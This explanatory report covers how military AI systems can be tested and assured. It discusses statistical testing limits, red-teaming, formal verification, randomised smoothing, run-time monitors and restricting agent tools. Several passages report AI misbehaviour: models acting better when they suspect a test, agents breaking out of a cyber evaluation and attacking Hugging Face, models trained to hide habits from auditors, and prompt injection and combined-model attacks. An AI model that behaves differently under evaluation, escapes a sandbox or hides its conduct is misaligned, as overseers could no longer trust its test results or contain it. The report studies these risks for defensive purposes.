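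More modest claims can still be tested. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, writes in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed numerical limits that others have attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it. Their earlier paper adds that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the advanced technology that protects a crew from the enemy also increases the risk of faults.

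A navy can check 2,995 ships, but combat jets are harder to test. If nothing went wrong in the four-hour flight that Collins reported for its Sidekick software, the flight supports only the claim that Sidekick fails less often than about once every 80 minutes. More flights will improve that figure, but no air force will fly enough hours to show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

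### Searching for failures instead of sampling them

Random tests are a poor guide to what an opponent can do. Suppose 1 in 10 million possible inputs makes the ship model fail. The 2,995 tests have about a 0.03% chance of including such an input, and the navy would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance.

An opponent can search much faster. Suppose the failure depends on seven painted deck panels, each in one of ten colours, and only one of the 10 million combinations causes it. If the model returns probabilities, and each correct colour moves it a little closer to the wrong label, the opponent can find the right colours one panel at a time, in at most 70 tries. Real models rarely respond this regularly, but many of the attacks described earlier exploit feedback of this kind.

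In red-teaming, people or programs act as the opponent, with a stated goal and level of access, and search for inputs that make the system fail. They find failures that random tests would almost never reach, and they learn how much effort each one takes. A failure they find is conclusive because anyone can repeat the input and see it. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, since the team may have lacked time, skill or the right idea. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested had looked almost perfect until stronger attackers tried them.

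Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, apply the same reasoning to reliability in general. They work at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for signs of deception, and they know of no evaluation that can guarantee that a model behaves as intended. They therefore propose a kind of background check, in which evaluators look for bad conduct such as disabling oversight, sabotaging a task or secretly gaining access to a restricted tool. The agency would write down its expectations before the evaluation, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

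An operator who hires two red teams to work separately can estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses in a system and the other finds 10, of which 4 are the same. The second team found a third of the first team's weaknesses, so it may have found about a third of all of them. That suggests a total of 30, of which the two teams together have found 18. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

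Red teams should also attack the assembled system. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two models and obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose which models to combine, so the experiment did not test a command system with several agents. But testing each model separately would have missed the weakness. Richard and colleagues found no unified public protocol for red-teaming such assemblies, even at the leading AI companies.

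### What access to the weights adds

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union about its AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Its example was auditing the system's inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated and argue that audits limited to inputs and outputs are not rigorous enough. An auditor who can only query the system has to guess which of a vast number of possible inputs matter, and that choice can bias the result.

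Access to the weights allows the deeper checks listed earlier. It also makes a good result more convincing, because a model that withstands an attacker with full access has passed a harder test than most real attackers could pose. Casper and colleagues conclude that an audit report should always state what access the auditors had, because readers can't interpret the result without knowing that.

*AuditBench* (2026) complicates their argument. Its researchers gave language models hidden habits, such as flattery or self-promotion, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then tried to identify each model's habit with different sets of tools. The most successful tools needed only to query the model, and they generated and varied their queries systematically. Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40% with its basic tools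 to 47% for models trained in one way, and made almost no difference for models trained in another way.

This suggests that current tools for reading a language model's internal activity are still weak. It doesn't show that the weights are useless, because an auditor who has them can use the query tools as well. How much the weights help also depends on the type of fault. A model that flatters its users will do so in ordinary conversation, so a patient questioner has a good chance of noticing. Most of the backdoor detectors described earlier need the weights, and so does the direct calculation of evasion attacks. A navy buying a ship-recognition model therefore has good reason to insist on getting the weights. A headquarters buying a chatbot may learn more from a good program of questioning than from weights that its staff lack the tools to read.

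### Models that recognise a test

A ship classifier cannot represent the difference between a trial and a patrol, but a language model may be able to, because tests often look artificial and its training text includes many descriptions of them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Both did better on records of AI agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

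In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model behaved differently when it believed it was being tested. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being evaluated. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened that belief and more common when they weakened it, so some of the improvement may appear only in tests.

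Outside testing had become harder by 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports that Apollo Research examined the model before release but gave no formal assessment. Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's real behavior in the time available, because its output so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cyber evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Richard and colleagues cite this failure, among others, as evidence that developers cannot yet evaluate their own models reliably. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The scoring evidently influenced what the agents did, although being in a test did not make them behave better.

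More testing does not correct the error that arises when a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will observe a rate of 0.5%, and running ten times as many tests will only give them a more precise estimate of that wrong figure. Simulations may also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the experiment by Vals AI, models became much more willing to mark military targets when told that the scene was a game.

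Military exercises are easy to recognise. US Army training scenarios often take place in a fictional country called Atropia, so a model that reads the name in an order has a strong clue that no real troops will move. Testers can reduce the problem by using past operational documents or by mixing unmarked test tasks into ordinary work. If they have the model's weights, they can also look for internal activity associated with suspecting a test and suppress it. When Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent.

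None of these results comes from a model on a military network. Pistillo and Stix concede that deliberate concealment by current models may not be an imminent danger, and they worry more about later models with greater abilities and permissions. A buyer should still treat a language model's good behavior in an obviously artificial test as weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

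Agents make testing harder in other ways, even when they behave the same way in tests as in service. Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mostly from US, UK and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices. They identified the assumptions behind each practice about the system under test, keeping only those that the description stated or directly implied. They also interviewed a dozen specialists. The review produced eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken.

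| What established testing assumes | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and try an example of each | The agent puts together new actions, and similar-looking ones can have very different effects |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent decides what to look up, so some inputs are unknown until it runs |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | Tools, databases or other agents may join after approval |
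| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | A small early variation changes all the later steps |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Memory changes the agent's behaviour without any declared change |
| The objective is fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation develops |
| Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | One agent's free text becomes another agent's input |
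| A person can understand the system and intervene in time | The agent adapts, and may produce recommendations faster than staff can check them |

One of their scenarios illustrates the first row. An agent that manages forces proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving away the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A conventional test plan would class both proposals as "reassign a unit" and might test only the first.

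The row on objectives raises a similar problem. An agent may change its priorities because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent. The two can look identical from outside, and Richard and colleagues found no established criterion for telling them apart.

Testing the whole system instead of its parts does not necessarily solve the problem either. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Testers of such a system could easily mistake chance variation for an improvement.

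### The claims that remain supportable

Richard and colleagues derive ten narrower claims about agents that evidence could support if testing methods mature. Three concern what an agent may do: that it is fit for a limited role, that testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks right, and that software checks dangerous actions against written rules before they happen. Three more concern change: telling real change from random variation, finding its cause, and spreading a correction everywhere it is needed in time for the mission. The other four are that testers can measure an assembled group of agents against its parts, observe the messages inside it, trace failures to their origin, and detect behaviour that appears only in the group.

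Testers can sample a limited role, such as "proposes supply routes for one brigade, using three approved databases", far more thoroughly than a broad one, such as "supports operational planning". Developers of self-driving cars already state limits of this kind for weather, road type and speed. Richard and colleagues warn that the comparison is only partial, because a battlefield is harder to describe in advance than a motorway and contains an enemy.

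Judging a sequence of steps is laborious, so developers increasingly use another language model for it. Richard and colleagues think these judges are better suited to exploration and triage than to certification. In the first benchmark with expert labels, no judge did well on every type of task. In another study, researchers rewrote an agent's recorded reasoning but left its actions unchanged, which raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. An enemy who could influence that text might get the judge to approve a bad plan.

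To distinguish a real change in behaviour from random variation, testers first run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record the normal range of results. If later behaviour falls outside that range, they can replay a recorded run, or alter only the memory and see whether the behaviour changes. For groups of agents, they can insert known errors into the messages between them and track how far each error spreads. One published list of 14 failure modes gives testers a starting point. Many of these methods have been described only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command work.

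The authors acknowledge other limits. They used public documents, which rarely record the informal skills used at test ranges, and classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. They chose interviewees through personal contacts. They ran no experiments, and mostly inferred the strain on each assumption from how agents and test methods work. They do not assess how to show that a person can supervise an agent, although they call this the largest gap.

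The inference is strongest for variation between runs and for instructions hidden in retrieved text, where other people's experiments support it, and weaker where it depends on an invented scenario. The paper therefore gives a buyer good reason to question a broad claim such as "tested for command and control", but it does not show that any particular fielded agent is unreliable.

### When test evidence expires

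Even sound evidence applies only to the system and conditions tested. The clearest example is when the supplier updates the model. The navy would ideally test another 2,995 ships, but it can learn something with less work by running the old and new versions on the same stored pictures. Suppose they disagree on 80 of 100,000. Staff identify the ships in those 80 pictures and find that the new version was right in 45, the old one in 25 and neither in 10. The new version therefore made 20 fewer errors, or 0.2 fewer per 1,000 pictures. Staff can ignore the other 99,920 pictures because the two versions were either both right or both wrong. The comparison measures the change in the error rate but not the rate itself, because it does not reveal the errors the versions share.

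Memory is harder to manage because it can change the agent while the software's version number stays the same. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that keeps the picture of nearby ships up to date from one watch to the next. It passes on its observations and its own inferences without distinguishing them, so a guess from Monday may look like a sighting by Thursday. Configuration records would show no change, so nobody would order a new test. Wiping or freezing the memory would keep the agent close to its state when it passed testing, but would also remove the continuity the navy bought it for.

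The number of tool combinations grows faster than the number of tools. An agent with 10 tools has 45 possible pairs, and one with 20 has 190, even ignoring the order of use. A document search tool and a messaging tool can each be harmless alone and pass their own tests, but an agent with both can send a secret file to the wrong person.

Evidence also becomes outdated when the world changes, even if the system stays the same, for instance when an enemy repaints its ships. The National Academies committee wanted platforms to record their sensor data and send it back for retraining and retesting. It noted that many commercial products for this work assume a constant, fast connection, which forward units often lack in a crisis. An operator may therefore be least able to update its evidence when conditions are changing fastest.

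Richard and colleagues recommend defining in advance what would invalidate a test result, such as a change of model or tools or behaviour outside the measured range, and making somebody responsible for acting on it. To detect such behaviour, an operator can keep a frozen copy of the approved system with its original memory, run a sample of live inputs through both the copy and the live system, and compare the answers. Automatic monitors help to catch sudden changes, but a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline. Nobody has yet established how large a change should trigger a new test or withdrawal from service, and Richard and colleagues consider this the main unresolved question.

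A usable certificate for the ship model might cover one version with one type of camera, in northern waters, for six months, and name the officer who decides what to do when any of these conditions changes.

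## Which guarantees are possible when the model itself cannot be trusted?

A test result covers only the kinds of input that the testers sampled. Other methods can prove a statement about every input in a defined set, or limit what a component can do however badly it behaves. Formal verification needs the model's weights, randomised smoothing and conformal prediction need only queries to the model, and run-time assurance needs no access to it. Each guarantee holds only under certain conditions, which an opponent will try to break.

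### Proofs that need the weights

Formal verification tries to prove that no input in a chosen set makes a network give an unsafe output. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the task as proving that Φ(x) ∉ S for every x in X, where Φ is the network, X is the set of inputs, which may be infinite, and S is the set of unsafe outputs.

The standard example is a family of 45 small networks, an early prototype for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and advises either "clear of conflict" or one of four turns. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write rules for them. For example, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never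 "clear of conflict" if it is close and on a collision course.

The difficulty comes from the network's 300 internal nodes. Each passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once it is fixed which of the two each node does, the rest is simple algebra, but 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can become impractically slow in the worst case. In practice, verifiers can rule out most combinations without examining them.

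In a tiny example network, the input x lies between −1 and 1, one node computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. The verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each node can reach 1, so a crude upper bound on the sum is 2, which is too high. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second node gives 0, and if x is negative, the first node gives 0. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the limit for every x. Leading tools repeat this cycle of bounding and splitting many thousands of times, and they return "unknown" if they run out of time.

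*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 such tools on rented servers, with a time limit for each question. The table gives some results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. "Refuted" means the tool found an input that breaks the rule.

| Network | Adjustable values | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu prototypes | 13,000 each | Does the advice obey a given rule? | 139 proved and 47 refuted, out of 186 |
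| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Does the label survive small changes to some or all pixels? | 18 proved, out of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | About 70,000 each | Does the label survive a change of 1/255 in every pixel? | 123 proved, out of 200 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Does the label survive a tiny camera movement? | 93 proved and 6 refuted, out of 100 |
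| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Does the label survive small changes to the pixels? | None proved and 36 refuted, out of 45 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 each | Does the label survive rewording? | 418 proved and 662 refuted, out of 1,080 |

The original checks on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now answer all 186 questions, each within a limit of about two minutes. The 47 refutations are also useful, because each gives engineers a specific situation in which a prototype breaks a rule.

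The number of weights is a poor guide to what tools can verify, as the other rows show. The winner settled every question about a network with 138 million weights, but only three-fifths of those about transformers roughly 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the design behind most language models, contain operations that are harder to bound tightly. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer questions, had also removed the easy ones. Another tool, ACT, claimed all 200 transformer proofs, but its score is weak evidence because it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition and the transformer set contains few breakable cases that would expose a false proof.

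The proofs also cover only very small changes. For the indoor classifiers, they typically covered a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre, and the vibration of a patrol aircraft would move a camera much further. Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this makes it less accurate. One classifier in the competition labelled 84% of ordinary pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove 66% of its labels stable against changes of 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures fell to 57% and 35%.

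Even a perfect verifier needs a precise statement to prove, and nobody knows how to write the most important one for a camera. The navy in the invented example could prove that changing any or all pixels by one brightness step would not alter the label on a particular photograph of a frigate. Proving this for 10,000 stored photographs would still prove nothing about the photograph the aircraft takes tomorrow. The navy wants to know that every picture of a frigate gets the label "frigate", but "every picture of a frigate" has no mathematical definition. If someone could supply one, the navy could use it to identify frigates and wouldn't need the model.

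Researchers have partly avoided this problem for a network that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft. They attached a second network that generates the camera's view from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. The verifier can then work with position and heading instead of pixels, and several tools settled all 60 questions about the combined network. But the proof applies only to views that the second network can generate, which are unlikely to include markings painted by an enemy.

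Verifiers can also be wrong. NeuralSAT came fourth in the competition despite 94 wrong or unsupported answers, while the winner had one. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but chips round their results, so an answer close to the limit may depend on the hardware. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, and its developers used the AI system Claude Code to write it over two months. A buyer might reasonably want more evidence than a good competition record before relying on such a tool in a safety case. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that separate software can check.

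These proofs are still far from covering large language models. The sentence filters in the table are tiny networks that sort numerical summaries of sentences, and the proofs don't cover the language model that produces the summaries. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies how the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, distribute their attention, not whether the model's answers are right. An analyst who asks about a ship's cargo cannot expect a proof that the reply is correct, both because the model is too large and because nobody has a formula that defines when a statement about cargo is true.

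A navy using a closed model would have to either ask the supplier to run the verifier or send an inspector who is permitted to run it. The result would apply only to that exact set of weights, so a retrained version would need a new proof.

### Adding noise to get a guarantee

Queries alone can't replace access to the model's weights in this kind of proof. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a query-only verifier that never approves a bad model may, in the worst case, need as many queries as there are possible inputs. For texts of ten word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 10⁴⁷ queries.

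Randomised smoothing gets round this by changing the system that the operator uses. The operator makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and asks the model to label them all. The system then returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, and p the probability that the model gives a noisy copy the winning label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved that the winning label cannot change as long as the picture changes by less than

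R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and p must be above one half. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the picture only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the model must give many of the same answers. If the picture changes by a distance d, the winning label's share cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of 0.3 could reduce the share from 90% to no less than 75%, and a change could not reduce it to 50% unless it was at least 0.64. The proof does not depend on what is inside the model, so it also holds for a closed product.

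Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). By this measure, a radius of 0.64 is small. The attack on the simple 10,000-pixel model, described earlier, changed every pixel by 0.01. That change is barely visible, but its distance is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, which is outside the radius. The visible patch in the same example changed 200 pixels by 0.5, a distance of about 7.1, or 11 times the radius.

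More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the picture. To cover the patch at p = 0.9, σ would have to be about 5.5, on a scale where black and white differ by only 1. Querying the model more helps very little. The operator has to estimate p from a sample, so even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about the true value of p. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, 1,000 unanimous copies certify a radius of about 1.2, and 100,000 certify only about 1.9.

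This takes time, and the patrol aircraft may have only seconds to label a ship. Chistyakova and Pautov list slow answers and lower accuracy on ordinary inputs among the reasons developers rarely build certified defences into their services. Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct label at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of pictures from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories.

The guarantee does not cover decoys, because a photograph of an inflatable tank is more than a slight alteration of a photograph of an empty field. Smoothing may certify that the decoy photograph's label is stable, but that label will be "tank", which is wrong.

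Other wrappers can defend against an adversarial patch by covering it. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, masks different parts of the picture in turn and compares the resulting labels. If the masks are large enough, at least one hides the whole patch. The method works with any classifier, and on ImageNet it certified 62% of pictures against one square patch covering 2% of the image. The operator must still assume a maximum patch size, which an enemy who paints the whole hull will exceed.

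*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the use of noise to training labels, so that a certificate covers a limited number of labels that an attacker has switched. The method could help against a hostile contractor who labels ship photographs, but it doesn't cover orange squares added to the photographs. It also requires control over training, which normally only the supplier has.

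### Giving the crew several possible labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the navy has 999 photographs of ships it has identified for certain. It ranks them by the probability the model gave to the correct label, from highest to lowest, and uses the 950th probability as the cut-off. If that is 17%, the crew will see every label to which the model gives at least 17% for a new picture. For a clear picture this may be only "tanker", and for a hazy one "tanker or frigate".

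If the next ship is drawn in the same way as the first 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being in the first 950, in which case the set contains the right label. This guarantee holds for any model, although a bad model will give long and useless sets. Ladner and colleagues report that one competition entrant uses a related method for networks that are too large for it to analyse exactly.

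The 95% is an average over all ships. If nine ships in ten are merchant vessels and the rest are warships, the system could meet its target while including the right label for 99% of merchant vessels but only 59% of warships.

The guarantee assumes that each new ship is like a random draw from the navy's photographs, and an opponent breaks that assumption when he paints his frigate in a pattern chosen to mislead the model. If the pattern cuts the model's probability for "frigate" to 1%, the label never appears in the set, yet the crew may still see "95% guaranteed" on the display. The guarantee also fails without an enemy if the photographs were taken in summer and the patrol takes place in winter fog. Some versions allow for small pixel changes, but they need longer sets and do not cover other changes. Conformal prediction is useful for telling a crew when the model is unsure about an ordinary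 ship, but the navy should not rely on it against deception.

### A monitor, a switching rule and a fallback

Run-time assurance is designed on the assumption that the model may do anything. A monitor tracks the state of the aircraft, a switching rule determines when the situation is becoming dangerous, and a simpler, verified fallback then takes control. The supplier doesn't have to reveal anything about the model, because none of the three parts uses information about its internal workings.

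Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight control system has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler second one based on the proven control laws of the 747. The main controller performs better, but safety doesn't depend on it alone.

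The switching rule must trigger the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft must stay above 150 metres and is descending at 50 metres per second. The monitor and the switch together take half a second, during which the aircraft loses 25 metres. The fallback then slows the descent by 20 metres per second every second, so it needs another 50² / (2 × 20) = 62.5 metres to stop the descent. The monitor must therefore switch at 237.5 metres. If the aircraft is descending twice as fast, the monitor must switch at 450 metres. A real rule would add a margin in case the dive steepens during the half-second.

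If the numbers are right, the aircraft stays above 150 metres however the AI behaves, even if someone has planted a backdoor in it. That makes run-time assurance particularly valuable for a closed model. The National Academies committee considered it impossible to test for every backdoor trigger and recommended monitoring for poor performance during use. Testers can simulate a backdoor to see whether such a monitor reacts.

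ASTM International set out the approach in its standard F3269, first published in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and later widened to aircraft systems in general. Under the standard, developers can concentrate the most demanding assurance work on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which are simple enough for such work. F3269 describes how to arrange these parts, but the developer still has to show that a particular monitor switches in time and that its fallback is safe.

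The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service since 2014, protects against a human pilot's mistakes in the same way. It repeatedly predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has not acted by the last moment, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control. In 2016 it saved a student who had lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

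Its designers put "do no harm" and "do not impede" ahead of preventing collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Taking over from an AI pilot involves the same trade-off, because doing so too early wastes performance the air force has paid for, and doing so too late may not save the aircraft.

A guarantee of this kind depends on the monitor's sensors. If an enemy spoofs satellite navigation, the monitor may compare the aircraft's path with the wrong part of the map. An independent radar altimeter helps because it measures height directly, but the enemy may try to jam that too. A car's monitor may have to cope with a dirty sensor, but rarely with someone who studies its switching rule. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, includes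 run-time monitoring among the properties of software-defined military systems and argues that developers still need to validate civilian methods under genuinely adversarial conditions.

An enemy can also exploit the fallback. The fallback for the uncrewed boats in the Navy's 2025 exercise was to stop, which would make them easy targets in wartime. An aircraft that climbs to safety may become visible to enemy radar. An enemy who learns what triggers the switch to the fallback could also try to trigger it. Engineers therefore need a fallback that is tolerable in combat as well as in peacetime.

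### What the X-62A flights showed

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. In December 2022, AI agents flew it for the first time in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. By September 2023, the teams had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month, an agent flew the aircraft in close-range mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

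Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the agent. DARPA reported in April 2024 that they never had to during the dogfights, and that the agents did not violate the training rules. That was an improvement on a 2020 DARPA simulation, in which the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, partly with head-on gun attacks that the rules forbid human pilots to practise.

The flights are good evidence that a learned agent can control a real fighter close to another aircraft and stay within limits that engineers have written down. They also show that a test team can change such software often and still get approval to fly it.

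DARPA did not publish who won the dogfights, so the public record reveals little about whether the agent fights better than a person. The 21 flights are also too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if none had needed a takeover, the 3/n rule for error-free tests would support only the claim that a takeover is needed on fewer than about one flight in seven. Nobody had to disconnect the agent during the dogfights, so they also didn't test whether a takeover mid-fight would succeed. An uncrewed jet will have no safety pilot aboard and must rely on automatic recovery.

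In the X-62A tests, the opponent was a known aircraft flown by a colleague. The agent did not have to decide whether that aircraft was hostile, and no enemy was trying to corrupt the agent's data. The results therefore support claims about controlled flight much better than claims about recognising targets.

### Rules cannot recognise a warship

A monitor works when the danger can be stated as a short calculation, for example one using altitude, speed, distance to another aircraft or the border of a permitted area. Identifying a warship cannot be reduced to such a calculation. A monitor would need its own way to recognise warships, and the navy needs an AI model for this task because no simple, verified method exists.

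Simple rules can still catch some wrong labels. If radar shows that a ship is 130 metres long, a program can reject the label "small trawler" without analysing the image. It can't reject "tanker", because many tankers are about that long. The program could also compare the label with the identity that the ship broadcasts by radio, but a captain who has painted his deck to deceive a camera will probably broadcast a false identity or none.

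Rules can also limit what follows from a wrong label. A program can refuse to pass on any target that is outside a permitted area, on the no-strike list or not authorised by a human. On an uncrewed jet, it can keep the weapon locked until a human authorises the strike. These checks prevent some terrible outcomes, but they do not protect a hospital ship inside the permitted area if the list omits it and the person who authorises the strike believes the wrong label.

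Run-time assurance is therefore strongest for software that flies an aircraft or steers a boat, and much weaker for software that identifies targets or interprets intelligence. A supplier who advertises run-time assurance should say which quantities the monitor checks. An ordinary monitor can support the claim that a system stays above 150 metres, but not the claim that it attacks only warships.

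### Two models instead of one

The navy could compare two models' labels for each ship and ask the crew to decide whenever the labels differ. If each model errs on 1% of ships and the errors are independent, both err on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of ships, or 1 in 10,000. The crew would have to settle about 2 disagreements per 100 ships, which seems a modest amount of extra work for such an improvement.

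The result changes sharply if some errors have a common cause, such as fog or a gap in shared training data. Suppose a tenth of each model's errors do. The common cause then makes both models fail together on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the ships. Their remaining errors coincide by chance on another 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or about 1 in 900, so a modest overlap removes most of the benefit.

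A third model would hardly help, because adding models reduces only the errors that coincide by chance. If the common cause affects all three, they err together on 0.001 + 0.009³ of the ships, or about 1 in 1,000.

Engineers have known for decades that people who work independently may still make correlated errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence task. Across a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because some parts of the task were difficult for many of the programmers.

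Commercial language models also share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

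That finding is awkward for a military buyer, who will usually want the most accurate models. The 60% doesn't measure how often two models will both be wrong, so it can't replace the one-tenth in the calculation above. It does show that when both are wrong, they will often give the same answer, in which case comparing their answers won't reveal the error. The figure also comes from ordinary test questions, and nobody has published comparable figures for the models on military networks. The navy would have to measure the overlap by running both candidates on the same ships, whose identities are already known, and counting the errors they share.

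The measured rate at which both models mislabel ordinary ships is too optimistic against an opponent, because he can look for a paint pattern that fools both. If a pattern deceives the first model 90% of the time and, when it does, also deceives the second 40% of the time, both models will mislabel 36% of the ships painted with it, however rarely they err together on ordinary ones.

Redundancy works better when the second check works on a different principle from the first. The same paint is unlikely to fool both a camera model and a radar measurement of the ship's length, although the two can still fail together. For the same reason, the Boeing 777's second controller is simpler than the first and has a different development history. On the patrol aircraft, a second camera model from another supplier would probably add less protection than a simple length check and a crew member with binoculars.

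### Restricting what an agent can do

An AI agent acts through tools such as searches, messages and file changes, and an operator can restrict those tools without understanding the model. Under the security principle of least privilege, every person or program gets only the access its task requires. An agent that helps assess ships' cargoes, for example, might be allowed to search three databases and save drafts in one folder, but not to send messages, alter records or give itself further access.

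Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce these limits. If they exist only as instructions in the model's prompt, a hostile document may override them. The document can still change what the agent requests when outside software enforces the limits, but the software blocks any request that exceeds them. The National Academies committee called limits on an adversary's access the first line of defence, and its examples include authentication, authorisation and rate limits. None of these methods is new, and an operator can apply them to a closed commercial model today.

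Search and messaging tools are more dangerous together than apart, so the operator can divide the work between two agents and give the one that reads outside documents no means of sending messages. Only values in a fixed form, such as a date, a weight or a port from an approved list, should pass between them, because free text could carry a hostile instruction from the documents to the second agent.

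*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, describes CaMeL, a research system built on similar lines. One model plans the task from the user's request and never sees the outside documents. A second model reads the documents but has no tools. Conventional code tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against written rules before the system uses a tool. On a public set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That loss seems acceptable for many uses, although the tasks were civilian.

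Some actions, particularly irreversible ones, should also require a person's approval, and the reviewer needs time to check more than the agent's own summary. Access that expires at the end of each task limits how long a hijacked agent can do damage. A log that the agent cannot edit lets investigators reconstruct what it did.

Each restriction also removes something useful. An agent that can consult only three databases will miss a shipping record in a fourth, and staff under pressure will ask for wider access. The operator should treat each request as a change to the system and test the new combination of tools before approving it.

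Permissions can reliably keep an agent from ordering a boarding party or sending a classified file abroad, but they cannot ensure that its assessments are true. An agent with these restrictions could still falsely write in a draft that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components, because the operator allows it to write drafts.

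## What do military rules require before such a system is fielded?

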